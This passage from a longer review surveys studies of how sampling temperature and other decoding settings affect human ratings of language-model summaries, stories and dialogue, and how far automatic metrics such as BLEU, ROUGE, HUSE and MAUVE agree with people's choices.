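The check used 120 source texts, 24 from each of five collections that range from very long Chinese fiction to European Union law. All five models summarised every text at T = 0, 0.3 and 0.7, with a nucleus threshold of 0.95 at the two higher settings. The raters came from Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, and had to pass a test of how closely their scores tracked those of experts; 167 of 787 candidates passed. Three raters read each source text with the human summary and the five model summaries,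 in random order and without labels.

The table shows how often the human summary beat the models on each criterion, so lower numbers are better for the models.

| Temperature | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| T = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The win rates within each column vary by at most 0.03, and no column steadily rises or falls. Differences this small may well be chance. If each of the 120 texts gave one independent win or loss, the standard error of a win rate would be about 0.045. Averaging over five models and three raters makes the true standard error smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for a difference of 0.03 to be meaningful.

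The wording of the prompt mattered more than the temperature. When Liu and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with a single sentence, the human win rate rose from 0.68 to 0.74 on faithfulness and from 0.42 to 0.50 on coherence. A team with a small budget for human evaluation would have learned more here by testing prompts than temperatures.

The study could still have missed some preferences. Raters compared models with a human writer, never one model's summary at T = 0 with the same model's summary at T = 0.7. Averaging over five models could also hide opposite responses in two of them. The highest temperature tested was 0.7, so win rates could still drop at 1.0, where the older studies found problems. Flat win rates could mean either that raters don't mind the extra randomness or that it hardly changed the summaries.

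### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues measured how people's ratings of text change with its probability, and found that ratings rise up to a point and then fall. A temperature at or near zero therefore may not be the best setting everywhere.

The researchers used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model received the first 20 words of a news article and continued them for exactly 30 tokens. The fixed length matters because each additional token lowers a text's total probability, so a short text would otherwise look probable just for being short. The researchers selected 100 continuations that covered a wide range of probabilities, and crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

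In early trials, some workers misread the labels and others gave the same answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues therefore admitted only people who labelled five test continuations correctly or nearly so, which left a pool of 146 raters from 550 candidates.

Ratings rose with the log probability of the text up to −58.09, which over 30 tokens corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 14% per token. Ratings fell as text became more probable than that, which Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap.

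The table below describes some of their examples. One prompt is about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team that has won its first four games. The prompt breaks off as it comes to the quarterback. The other prompt is a complaint about a company's phone menu. The third column is the typical probability per token, calculated from the second column.

| Prompt | Log-probability | Per token | Continuation |
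|---|---|---|---|
| Phone menu | −229 | 0.05% | Strings of letters and fragments of names |
| Phone menu | −86 | 6% | A sensible complaint that carries on from the prompt |
| Falcons | −74 | 8% | The quarterback has kept the team afloat, with a remark about a teammate |
| Phone menu | −23 | 46% | A few words about a phone number, then the prompt again |
| Falcons | −14 | 63% | The team is "in the thick of the NFC South race", then the prompt again |

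In both of the most probable examples, the model copies its prompt word for word. Once it starts copying, each next word is easy to predict, so the text gets a high probability but contains no new information.

Sampling at T = 1 seldom produces text more probable than the turning point. On one prompt, 99.5% of the samples were less probable than that, though on some other prompts nearly half could be more probable. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the turning point varies with the prompt. The figure of −58.09 comes from 100 continuations by one small model, so the shape of the curve matters more than the exact number.

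### Ratings at equal diversity

Zhang and colleagues then used the same pool of raters to compare ways of controlling randomness. They tested temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, along with five settings of nucleus sampling and five of top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens. For each setting, they generated ten continuations of each of 48 prompts. A rater saw five continuations of one prompt, each from a different setting. Raters often disagreed about how to label a single continuation but agreed more about which of two was better, so the researchers turned the labels into more than 38,000 paired comparisons.

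Zhang and colleagues found that sampling at T = 1 with nothing cut off gave the most diverse text and the lowest ratings. Reducing diversity tended to raise the ratings whichever method they used. They also compared the methods at equal entropy, so that no method could score higher just by being less random. The ratings were about the same over a wide range of entropies, but at low entropy nucleus sampling was rated highest, top-k second and temperature lowest. So lowering the temperature is the least effective of the three ways to get careful, low-diversity text from a model like this one.

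Less diverse settings did well even though the most probable text did badly, probably partly because the continuations were short. In 30 tokens, a model has room to repeat a 20-word prompt about once, whereas in a story of several hundred words it can repeat a phrase until the end.

People's ratings of a text depend on more than its total probability. Zhang and colleagues paired samples drawn at T = 0.7 with samples drawn at T = 1 that had the same total probability, and raters clearly preferred the ones drawn at 0.7. Texts with the same total probability can still differ in how likely their individual words are. Four tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a total probability of about 0.008, and so do three tokens at 0.9 followed by one at 0.011. Low temperatures favour the first kind of text over the second, which contains a very unlikely word that can ruin a sentence.

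### Why stories differ from summaries

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compares the same decoding methods on several tasks, three of which have human ratings that bear on temperature. BART, a model trained for summarisation, summarised news articles. DialoGPT, a conversational version of GPT-2, replied to messages. Two sizes of GPT-2, further trained on stories from an online writing forum, wrote stories from short prompts. Five people on Prolific rated each of 200 outputs per method on an eight-point scale.

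They didn't sweep the temperature, but the methods they compared include greedy decoding and plain sampling at T = 1. The last column of the table gives the share of the larger GPT-2's stories that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase of at least two words appeared three or more times in a row until the text stopped.

| Method | Dialogue rating | Summary rating | Stories ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
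| Greedy (T = 0) | 4.7 | 3.7 | 98% |
| Beam search, five candidates | 4.5 | 5.2 | 91% |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.5% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.85 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 6% |
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.1% |

For dialogue and summaries, T = 0 (greedy decoding) clearly beat T = 1. In dialogue, greedy decoding did about as well as any other method. For summaries, raters put it below both top-k and nucleus sampling, and put beam search well above all three. Wiher and colleagues conclude that methods that seek out the most probable text work better on tasks with a narrow range of acceptable outputs. The beam search results fit that conclusion, even outscoring the human-written summaries, but no temperature setting can reproduce beam search. Among the methods that choose one token at a time, a moderate amount of randomness produced the best summaries, as in the book-summary sweep.

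For stories, the order was reversed. In nearly every case, the best-rated output from the non-random methods ranked below the worst-rated output from the random ones. The loops are an obvious reason. Fewer than 1% of outputs in the other tasks ended in a loop, so an experiment on summaries or dialogue would not have revealed the problem.

Perplexity shows how far into the likelihood trap these stories were. It is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. The greedy stories had a perplexity of about 1.1, compared with 19 to 24 for the stories people had written. This is far below the turning point that Zhang and colleagues measured, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, although the comparison is rough because their figure comes from news text and a different version of GPT-2.

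The relationship between diversity and quality also varied by task. In summarisation, methods with more varied outputs got lower ratings. In story writing, diversity and quality rose together, since a method that loops produces text that is both repetitive and bad. Translation resembled summarisation, but the evidence comes from BLEU and similar metrics. Wiher and colleagues did not use crowdworkers for translation because earlier research had found crowdworkers' judgements too variable to improve on automatic scores.

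These results show that the problem is at T = 0, but they don't show which temperature is best for a story. Each random method used a single fixed setting, and no temperature between 0 and 1 was tested.

### Creative writing by newer models

People seem most likely to want a higher temperature for creative writing, but there are few human ratings of recent models on this task at several temperatures.

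In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the common belief that raising the temperature makes a model more creative. They gave Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, the prompt "Write a story." and varied only the temperature. They limited sampling to the 50 most probable tokens because the text otherwise stops making sense at high temperatures. People then rated stories for novelty, typicality (how typical they were of a story), cohesion (whether the sentences connect and the grammar is sound) and coherence (whether the story is easy to follow).

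Higher temperatures were associated with slightly more novelty and moderately less coherence. Typicality and cohesion showed no relationship with temperature. These ratings don't establish one preferred setting, because readers may differ in how much coherence they would give up for novelty, but they suggest that raising the temperature adds little novelty for the coherence it loses. An analysis of stories generated at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2 was consistent with these ratings. It placed each story in a numerical space where similar texts lie close together, and stories generated at higher temperatures generally did not fall in new regions of that space.

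Peeperkorn and colleagues judged the other stories against the greedy one (T = 0). That would have made little sense with the GPT-2 models above, whose greedy stories nearly always looped. T = 0 may therefore be much less damaging for a model trained to follow instructions than the older results suggest, although raters in this study judged stories from only one prompt.

More recent work on creative writing has tended to fix the temperature and vary something else. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4 Turbo and human volunteers write short stories in stages, with a plan, a draft and two revisions. The model ran at T = 0.5 because an earlier study of joint writing by people and AI had found that moderately low temperatures gave the most creative results with little loss of diversity. On a seven-point scale, 227 raters gave the model's stories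 an average of 5.10 for creativity and the human stories 4.35. The model's stories were also much more alike, with a diversity score of 0.19 against 0.53 for the human stories.

Li and colleagues repeated the all-AI condition at T = 1 and found that diversity increased but stayed below the human level. They also switched from a constant random seed (the number that starts the random draws) to a new seed for every request, so temperature may not account for all of the increase. They reported only diversity for this second batch and left the effect on creativity to future work, so it is unknown whether raters would have liked these more varied stories more or less than those written at 0.5.

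## Why do people favour less varied output, and what do their ratings miss?

People often favour less varied output because extra randomness brings extra mistakes, and one mistake can spoil a text. They also seem to like familiar wording a little for its own sake, though that is harder to establish. Ratings of single texts miss how alike a model's outputs are. Training on human preferences builds some of this taste into the model, and changing the temperature afterwards can have much less effect.

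### Small error rates add up

Suppose each token has the same small chance ε of being an error that a reader would notice and mark the text down for. If errors are independent, a text of L tokens has none with probability (1 − ε)^L.

| Chance of a bad token | Clean texts, 30 tokens | Clean texts, 100 tokens | Clean texts, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 94% | 82% | 55% |

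A rater with no opinion about variety would still strongly prefer texts from the second row.

A moderate drop in temperature can cut the error rate this much. Suppose that at every step a model has ten good tokens with probability 0.098 each and twenty bad ones with probability 0.001 each. The bad tokens' combined probability is 2% at T = 1, about 0.2% at T = 0.67 and 8.6% at T = 1.5. The good tokens here stay equally likely at every temperature, so lowering the temperature makes errors rarer without reducing the variety of good tokens. Real models usually give good tokens very unequal probabilities, so lowering the temperature also suppresses the rarer good ones.

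Errors in real text also tend to cluster, because a nonsensical word makes further nonsense more likely. At the same average error rate, more texts are therefore free of errors than the table shows. Longer texts are still more likely to contain an error, which helps explain why raters can object to a temperature at which almost every word looks fine.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this trade-off in 14 language models. They define validity as the probability that an output is acceptable, and diversity as the effective number of acceptable outputs the model produces (the exponential of their entropy) divided by the number that exist. In one test, they asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for random sequences of two, three or four digits. Every sequence of the right length is acceptable, so they could compute both quantities exactly.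 Raising the temperature spread probability over more of the acceptable sequences but also made unacceptable output more likely. The trade-off was worse for longer sequences.

They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which probabilities fall geometrically with rank and acceptable tokens always rank above unacceptable ones. If m positions in the text allow more than one acceptable token, then output with near-perfect validity can have a diversity of at most about 2^(−m) at any temperature, or about 0.1% with ten such positions.

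Real models rank some bad tokens above acceptable ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested candidate tokens down to rank 80,000 at one step of a story by a Qwen3.5 model. They completed the story from each token and had another model judge the results. Acceptable tokens turned up far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones. The researchers then restricted the first two steps to tokens already judged acceptable and sampled normally after that. The outputs averaged 0.40 on a diversity score based on meaning, compared with 0.25 for unfiltered sampling at the temperature that gave the most diversity with a validity of at least 0.8. The scores varied a lot between prompts, but the result suggests that these models can write good, varied text that temperature alone doesn't bring out. When raters mark down high-temperature output, they may be reacting to the errors that come with the variety.

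If error accumulation explains the preference for low temperatures, that preference should weaken as models make fewer errors. The 2026 summaries fit this prediction, since raters barely distinguished T = 0 from T = 0.7. But error accumulation can't explain a preference between two error-free texts.

### What a single text cannot show

In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) worked out how to measure what ratings of single texts miss. A judge has to say whether a text comes from a person or from the model, when each is equally likely. The score is twice the error rate of the best possible judge, which they call the optimal discriminator. It is 1 if the model is exactly as likely as people to write any given text, because even the best judge is then wrong half the time, and 0 if people and the model never write the same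 text.

The best judge needs only two numbers for each text: the probability that a person would write it for this prompt, p_ref, and the probability that the model would, p_model. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person wrote it is

p_ref / (p_ref + p_model)

so the judge should answer "person" whenever p_ref is the larger.

Suppose a news story has four equally good headlines. People write each a quarter of the time, and the model always writes the first. The best possible judge attributes the first headline to the model and the others to people, and errs only when a person wrote the first one. If half the headlines come from people, that happens in one trial in eight, so the score, which is twice the error rate, is 0.25. A human judge who doesn't know that the model always writes the first headline sees an ordinary headline every time and can only guess, which gives a score of 1.

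Nobody knows p_ref for real text, so Hashimoto and colleagues replaced the two probabilities with two features that they could measure:

- The first is the logarithm of the model's probability for the sentence, divided by the sentence's length.
- The second is the average of 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how typical the sentence is, from 0 (invalid) to 5 (very typical).

In a check on Reddit comments, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often a sentence occurred.

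For each task and temperature they collected 100 human sentences and 100 model sentences. A simple classifier then guessed the source of each sentence from the 16 others closest to it on the two features. Twice its error rate is the score they call HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). Repeating the calculation with the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, the human-judged part. The diversity part is

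HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

HUSE-D falls below 1 when the model's probabilities help the classifier find differences that the ratings miss. In the headline example, HUSE-Q would be 1 and HUSE-D would be 0.25.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q (human-judged) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Summarisation | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
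| Dialogue | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Dialogue | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The summarisation task was to write a headline for a news story, and the dialogue task was to reply to a Reddit comment. In both, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 made it almost impossible to tell the model's sentences from human ones by their ratings. Someone who looked only at the ratings would therefore choose 0.7, even though the overall score was higher at 1.0. For headlines, the overall score halved at 0.7, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. For dialogue, it fell from 0.56 to 0.49, which could easily be noise with only 200 sentences.

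One of the news stories reported that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had dismissed their president and general manager. A person wrote the headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and the model wrote a plainer one about the sacking. Raters gave both an average of 4.3. "Front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two jobs, so the model had almost no chance of writing the human headline at T = 0.7, which the ratings don't reflect.

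For HUSE-Q, crowdworkers rated how typical each sentence was, which isn't the same as how good it was. A value of 0.92 means that the ratings hardly separate the model's sentences from people's, but it doesn't show which ones people would rather read. HUSE is also more reliable for detecting a poor match than for confirming a good one, because a classifier with imperfect features can miss differences that the best possible classifier would catch. Computing HUSE also requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't release.

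Hashimoto and colleagues raise a more basic objection to requiring diversity, which is that some tasks need only one good answer. A newspaper prints one headline per story, and an editor who gets a good one loses nothing if the model could never have written others. For that editor, T = 0.7 is better, and the fall in HUSE-D doesn't matter. They defend the diversity requirement for open-ended tasks such as dialogue and stories, where people reasonably expect a different answer next time.

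Sameness can also matter when many users each want only one text. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) counted the characters' names in stories from 20 models. With an ordinary prompt, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, and names such as Elara and Elias recurred often. A rater who reads one story has no reason to mark it down for a heroine called Elara, but an editor who receives fifty submissions would quickly notice the repeated names.

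People do notice sameness when a task asks them to compare texts. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) showed annotators a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and asked which of the two had the closer narrative. Two people judged each of 100 sets and agreed on 86% of them. When the reference came from one model and the choice was between a human story and a story by a different model, they picked the model's story 91% of the time. Even when the reference was human, they picked a model's story over another human's 73% of the time, though there were only 11 such sets. Nadeem and colleagues doubted that people can easily estimate diversity, which may well be true of a large batch but seems much less true of a few stories side by side.

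### A taste for the familiar

Raters might also favour predictable text because it feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias. It cites a long line of psychological research in which people came to like things they had met before, and judged statements more truthful when they were easy to process.

To look for the bias in ratings of model output, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and asked whether the more predictable answer also got the higher helpfulness score. They measured predictability as ℓ, the average log-probability per token under a base model, which is a model that has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. The chance that the first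 answer wins is then

P(first answer more helpful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)))

α would be zero if predictability made no difference. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving the gap in predictability from one standard deviation below average to one above raised an answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. With the lower estimate, the chance rose from roughly 41% to 59%.

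A second analysis of all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for differences in correctness, gave a slightly lower α of 0.46 to 0.49. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence about people because some of the preferences came from GPT-4 and the comparison did not control for correctness.

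The HelpSteer result is solid as a correlation, but it is less clear that people prefer familiar text for its own sake, because two equally correct answers can still differ in other ways that matter. A well-organised answer is probably both more helpful and easier to predict than a rambling one, and the analysis would count a preference for good organisation as typicality bias. The correlation also can't hold at every level of probability, since ratings fall for the most probable text, an effect known as the likelihood trap. I read α as an upper estimate of the preference for familiarity itself, and a bias of that size would mostly affect choices between answers that are otherwise nearly equal.

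### How preference training builds the taste in

Close judgements between answers matter a lot once they become training data. After learning to predict text, most models learn to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many then train on choices between pairs of answers, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The effect of a bias in those choices follows from the result of Korbak and colleagues, in which the best distribution is proportional to p(y) exp(s(y)/β), with p for the original model, s for the reward and β for the penalty on departing from p. Zhang, Yu and colleagues split the score into the answer's real usefulness u(y) and a bonus for typicality, α log p(y). Substituting gives

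p(y) exp(s(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor is constant among equally useful answers, which leaves p raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. This is equivalent to sampling whole texts at a temperature of 1/γ, which is below 1 whenever α is positive. A request for a joke about coffee has many equally good answers, so even a slight bias towards familiar ones can determine which jokes the model repeatedly produces.

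The derivation gives the direction of the effect, but its size is hard to estimate. The estimate of 0.57 is for log-probability averaged per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so for answers of 100 tokens the matching α is only 0.0057. With β = 0.1, the equivalent temperature would be about 0.95, which is hardly any change. With β = 0.01, it would be about 0.64.

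This sharpening also makes the model less responsive to temperature. For the three tokens in the earlier example, with scores 2, 1 and 0, raising T from 0.5 to 1 lowers the top token's probability from 0.87 to 0.67. If training multiplies those scores by five, to 10, 5 and 0, the same increase in T lowers it only from 0.99995 to 0.993, so the user will still almost always get the same token.

Thennal D K and Hatzel found a pattern like this in stories. They generated stories at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 with three successive versions of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, taken after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They measured self-similarity, which is how often a reference story is closer to a second story by the same version than to a story from another source. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the SFT version's self-similarity fell from 99.2% at T = 0.2 to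 76.9% at T = 1.0. Temperature had no appreciable effect on the other two versions, and changing p between 0.85 and 1 had no consistent effect on any of the three.

The result covers only one family of models, and the judgements came from a small trained model that agreed with human annotators 77% of the time. The measure is also relative, so a version's stories could become more varied and still resemble one another more than they resemble stories from other sources. Even so, the result makes it more likely that ratings of the 2026 summaries stayed nearly flat because the extra randomness hardly changed the text.

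### Where the variety goes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes before preference training, also narrows a model's output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to write poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%. SFT removed more than half of the base model's variety, so typicality bias in the preference data cannot explain all of the loss.

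Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found an even earlier loss in short stories sampled at T = 1. They used an unrelated base model to measure how surprising each token was. In the Zephyr family, stories from the SFT version were 24.9% less surprising than those from the family's own base model, and stories from the DPO version were 24.0% less surprising. For OLMo-2 the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, nearly all of the change came with SFT, and preference training added nothing. However, this measures predictability rather than variety, and a model could write ten equally predictable stories that have little in common.

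The training stage that reduces diversity most also depends on the model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three kinds of training. Think lost most of its diversity at SFT, while Instruct lost most at DPO. Reinforcement learning made Think's output more diverse on most tasks, but on a set of school mathematics problems it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. That reduction may not matter for mathematics if the model has settled on a method that works.

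A different prompt can recover some of the missing variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked the DPO version of Tulu 3 for several poems at once, each with an estimate of its probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. The diversity score rose from 10.8% to about 30%. People also rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average was 1.83 with ordinary prompts and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. The jokes came from other models, so the two results together suggest that the method works on models other than Tulu.

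### Fine-tuning does not always narrow output

Fine-tuning can also make a model's output more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If people split evenly between two answers to a survey question, their collision probability is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. A model that splits 90 to 10 has a collision probability of 0.82. The ratio of the model's collision probability to people's is 1.64, and a ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

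They tested four small models that had already been through assistant training, using questions from three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on real people's answers. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every combination of model and survey had a median ratio within 10% of 1. Smaller amounts of data could move the ratio further from 1. The model that began closest to human variety rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

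In a second experiment, the same models wrote computer programs, and the researchers compared the programs' structure instead of looking for exact matches. Before fine-tuning, two of the models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four towards the human level of variety.

The mathematics explains why the change can go either way. Write p for the human probabilities of the possible answers, q for the fine-tuned model's, and b for the average error in q over repeated training runs. The expected gap in collision probability is

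E[Σ qᵢ²] − Σ pᵢ² = Σ Var(qᵢ) + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

The first two terms on the right are never negative, so they contribute to sameness. The last is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers that people favour, and it can outweigh the others. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's, so a model that imitates people closely enough must match their variety.

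This is compatible with the losses at SFT in the other studies. Survey answers and human programs include the full range of what people do, while assistant training uses a selected set of good answers. If those answers resemble one another, a model that imitates them well will produce similar answers too, and more varied examples should help. Preference training is harder to correct this way because a bias towards typical text changes the distribution that the training aims for. Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more preferences of the same kind leaves that target unchanged.

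## Do automatic metrics and people pick the same temperature for the same model?

Automatic metrics and people often pick the same temperature when the metric is BLEU or ROUGE and the task has a narrow range of good answers. Both gave the best results to very low temperatures for emergency warnings and for summaries of Reddit posts. Metrics that compare a set of outputs with a set of human texts give higher scores to more varied outputs and are best at temperatures near 1, where raters usually give lower marks. The literature seems to contain no clear case in which BLEU peaks at a higher temperature than the one raters prefer. The closest examples are two very small gaps in the emergency-warning data.

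### Emergency warnings

Gonella and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of their warning-writing model. The plain version's prompt contained only the events of the crisis, and the other's also included official safety guidelines for that type of emergency. The table shows BLEU for all five languages together and how many times the annotators chose each temperature.

| Temperature | BLEU, plain | Choices, plain | BLEU, guidelines | Choices, guidelines |
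|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.0 | 0.111 | not shown | 0.116 | not shown |
| T = 0.8 | 0.134 | not shown | 0.135 | not shown |
| T = 0.6 | 0.158 | 41 | 0.154 | 33 |
| T = 0.4 | 0.169 | 62 | 0.165 | 71 |
| T = 0.2 | 0.177 | 146 | 0.171 | 132 |

For the plain version, BLEU rose with every drop in temperature, and the annotators chose T = 0.2 in 146 of 249 cases (59%). T = 0.2 also came first in every language for both versions. If the three temperatures had been equally good, the chance of T = 0.2 coming first in all ten results would be about 1 in 59,000. The results aren't fully independent, since the same person judged both versions in each language, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

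The annotators didn't see outputs at temperatures 0.8 and 1.0 because automatic scoring had ruled them out. But they chose outputs steadily less often as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.6, so a second peak at a higher temperature is unlikely. The results are less conclusive at the low end because 0.2 was the lowest temperature tested. BLEU and annotator preference could both peak below it, possibly at different temperatures.

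One would expect metrics and people to agree on this task, because an odd word counts against a warning on every criterion the annotators used. The references also favour low temperatures, because they are probably more predictable than warnings people would write from scratch. A language model wrote the original English warnings, which experts reviewed and native speakers translated. Length had little effect, because the fine-tuned warnings at T = 0.2 were almost as long as the references.

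The metrics and the annotators agreed on temperature but not on other questions about the same outputs. In Bulgarian, the annotator rejected all three warnings for 13 of the 50 events when the prompt included the guidelines, and for none with the plain prompt. BLEU at T = 0.2 was only slightly lower with the guidelines (0.128 against 0.138), too small a difference to show that so many events had no usable warning. The English annotator preferred the plain version overall, although BLEU and ROUGE-L were mostly higher with the guidelines.

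### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues ran two sweeps on models that summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. One varied the temperature and the nucleus threshold to find the best settings for their human evaluations. Very low temperatures did better than either moderate temperatures or nucleus sampling, so they used T = 0 from then on. Hired labelers, whose preferences are the paper's main measure of quality, presumably judged this sweep. The other sweep used ROUGE, and T = 0 was also best.

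ROUGE nevertheless did not always rank the models as the labelers did. Some models had learned only by imitating human summaries, and others were trained further on labelers' preferences. The labelers clearly preferred the models with feedback training. A feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human reference in 61% of comparisons, while an imitation-only model ten times its size did so in 43%. At T = 0, however, the feedback-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the imitation-only ones. At higher temperatures, they had higher scores. That would make sense if feedback training concentrates a model's probabilities, since raising the temperature then does less damage.

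A metric can find the right temperature for a model and still rank models incorrectly. Part of the explanation is that a temperature sweep averages over many outputs. When Stiennon and colleagues compared two summaries by the same imitation-only model at the same temperature, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is nearly useless for choosing between two summaries, but over 1,000 comparisons it is more than four standard errors above chance, so even a weak tendency to agree with people can identify the better of two settings. Averaging can't help if the metric has no such tendency or tends to disagree with people. For summaries by a feedback-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%.

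Selecting by a metric also has few chances to go wrong in a temperature sweep, because there are only a handful of settings of the same model to choose from. Stiennon and colleagues tested much stronger selection by drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post and keeping the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of summaries drawn increased, human preference for the selected ones peaked early, and at a much lower level than when a model trained on labelers' choices made the selection. The result at T = 0 therefore supports using ROUGE to set the temperature on this task, but not to measure what people want from a summary.

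The low optimum may not apply to other summaries either, since Wu and colleagues' raters preferred temperatures of 0.3 to 0.6 for summaries of book passages.

### Corpus BLEU and ratings of news sentences

Nadeem and colleagues also evaluated the same model with BLEU and with people, but they were comparing sampling methods. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on news and gave it the first ten tokens of a sentence to complete. They varied the settings for temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling and measured the quality and diversity of the results, using corpus BLEU as the automatic measure of quality.

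When the researchers tuned the three methods to the same diversity, their quality was about equal by both corpus BLEU and average human rating. Another method, which removes tokens at random from the list of candidates but always keeps the most probable one, also matched the standard methods on corpus BLEU, and a human evaluation confirmed the result.

Corpus BLEU was much lower for a method that adjusts the temperature at every step to keep the entropy constant. The method raises the temperature where the model is confident, such as in the middle of a fixed phrase. Its sentences tended to break down into strings of unrelated words, so a reader would probably agree with the low score.

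Nadeem and colleagues compare corpus BLEU with human ratings in a pair of plots but give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how well BLEU would predict the rating of a particular temperature. Both plots show quality falling as diversity rises, so someone who maximised quality alone would move towards the low end of the temperature range with either measure. The two measures agree partly because raters judged how expected a sentence would be in a news article, and corpus BLEU gives higher scores to phrasing that is common in news articles.

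### A metric that counts missing variety

MAUVE is a distribution-matching metric, which means it scores how closely a whole set of outputs resembles a whole set of human texts. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, describe its calculation:

1. Collect human texts and model texts, typically several thousand of each.
2. Use a language model to turn every text into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together.
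3. Sort all the vectors into 500 clusters.
4. Find the share of the human texts, P, and of the model texts, Q, in each cluster. A small constant added to each count prevents shares of zero.
5. Measure how far apart P and Q are.

For the last step, they mix the two sets of shares:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

KL(P‖R), the KL divergence of P from this mixture, is large when people write kinds of text that the model rarely produces. KL(Q‖R) is large when the model produces kinds of text that people rarely write. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points

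( exp(−5 KL(P‖R)), exp(−5 KL(Q‖R)) )

trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with nothing in common score close to 0.

The earlier example of a news story with four equally good headlines shows why this score differs from an average rating. If we treat each headline as a cluster and leave out the small constant, a model that always writes the first headline scores about 0.07. A model that writes gibberish one time in ten, and otherwise uses all four headlines equally often, scores about 0.92. Raters who see one headline at a time would prefer the first model because it never writes gibberish.

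Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on continuations of web text generated by four sizes of GPT-2. The human scores in the table come from crowdworkers who chose which of two texts seemed more human-like, and higher scores are better.

| Model | MAUVE, greedy (T = 0) | MAUVE, T = 1 | MAUVE, nucleus | Human score, T = 1 | Human score, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.91 | −27.5 | −15.8 |
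| Medium | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.94 | −30.8 | −3.4 |
| Large | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.95 | −6.9 | 12.6 |
| XL | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 9.0 | 15.7 |

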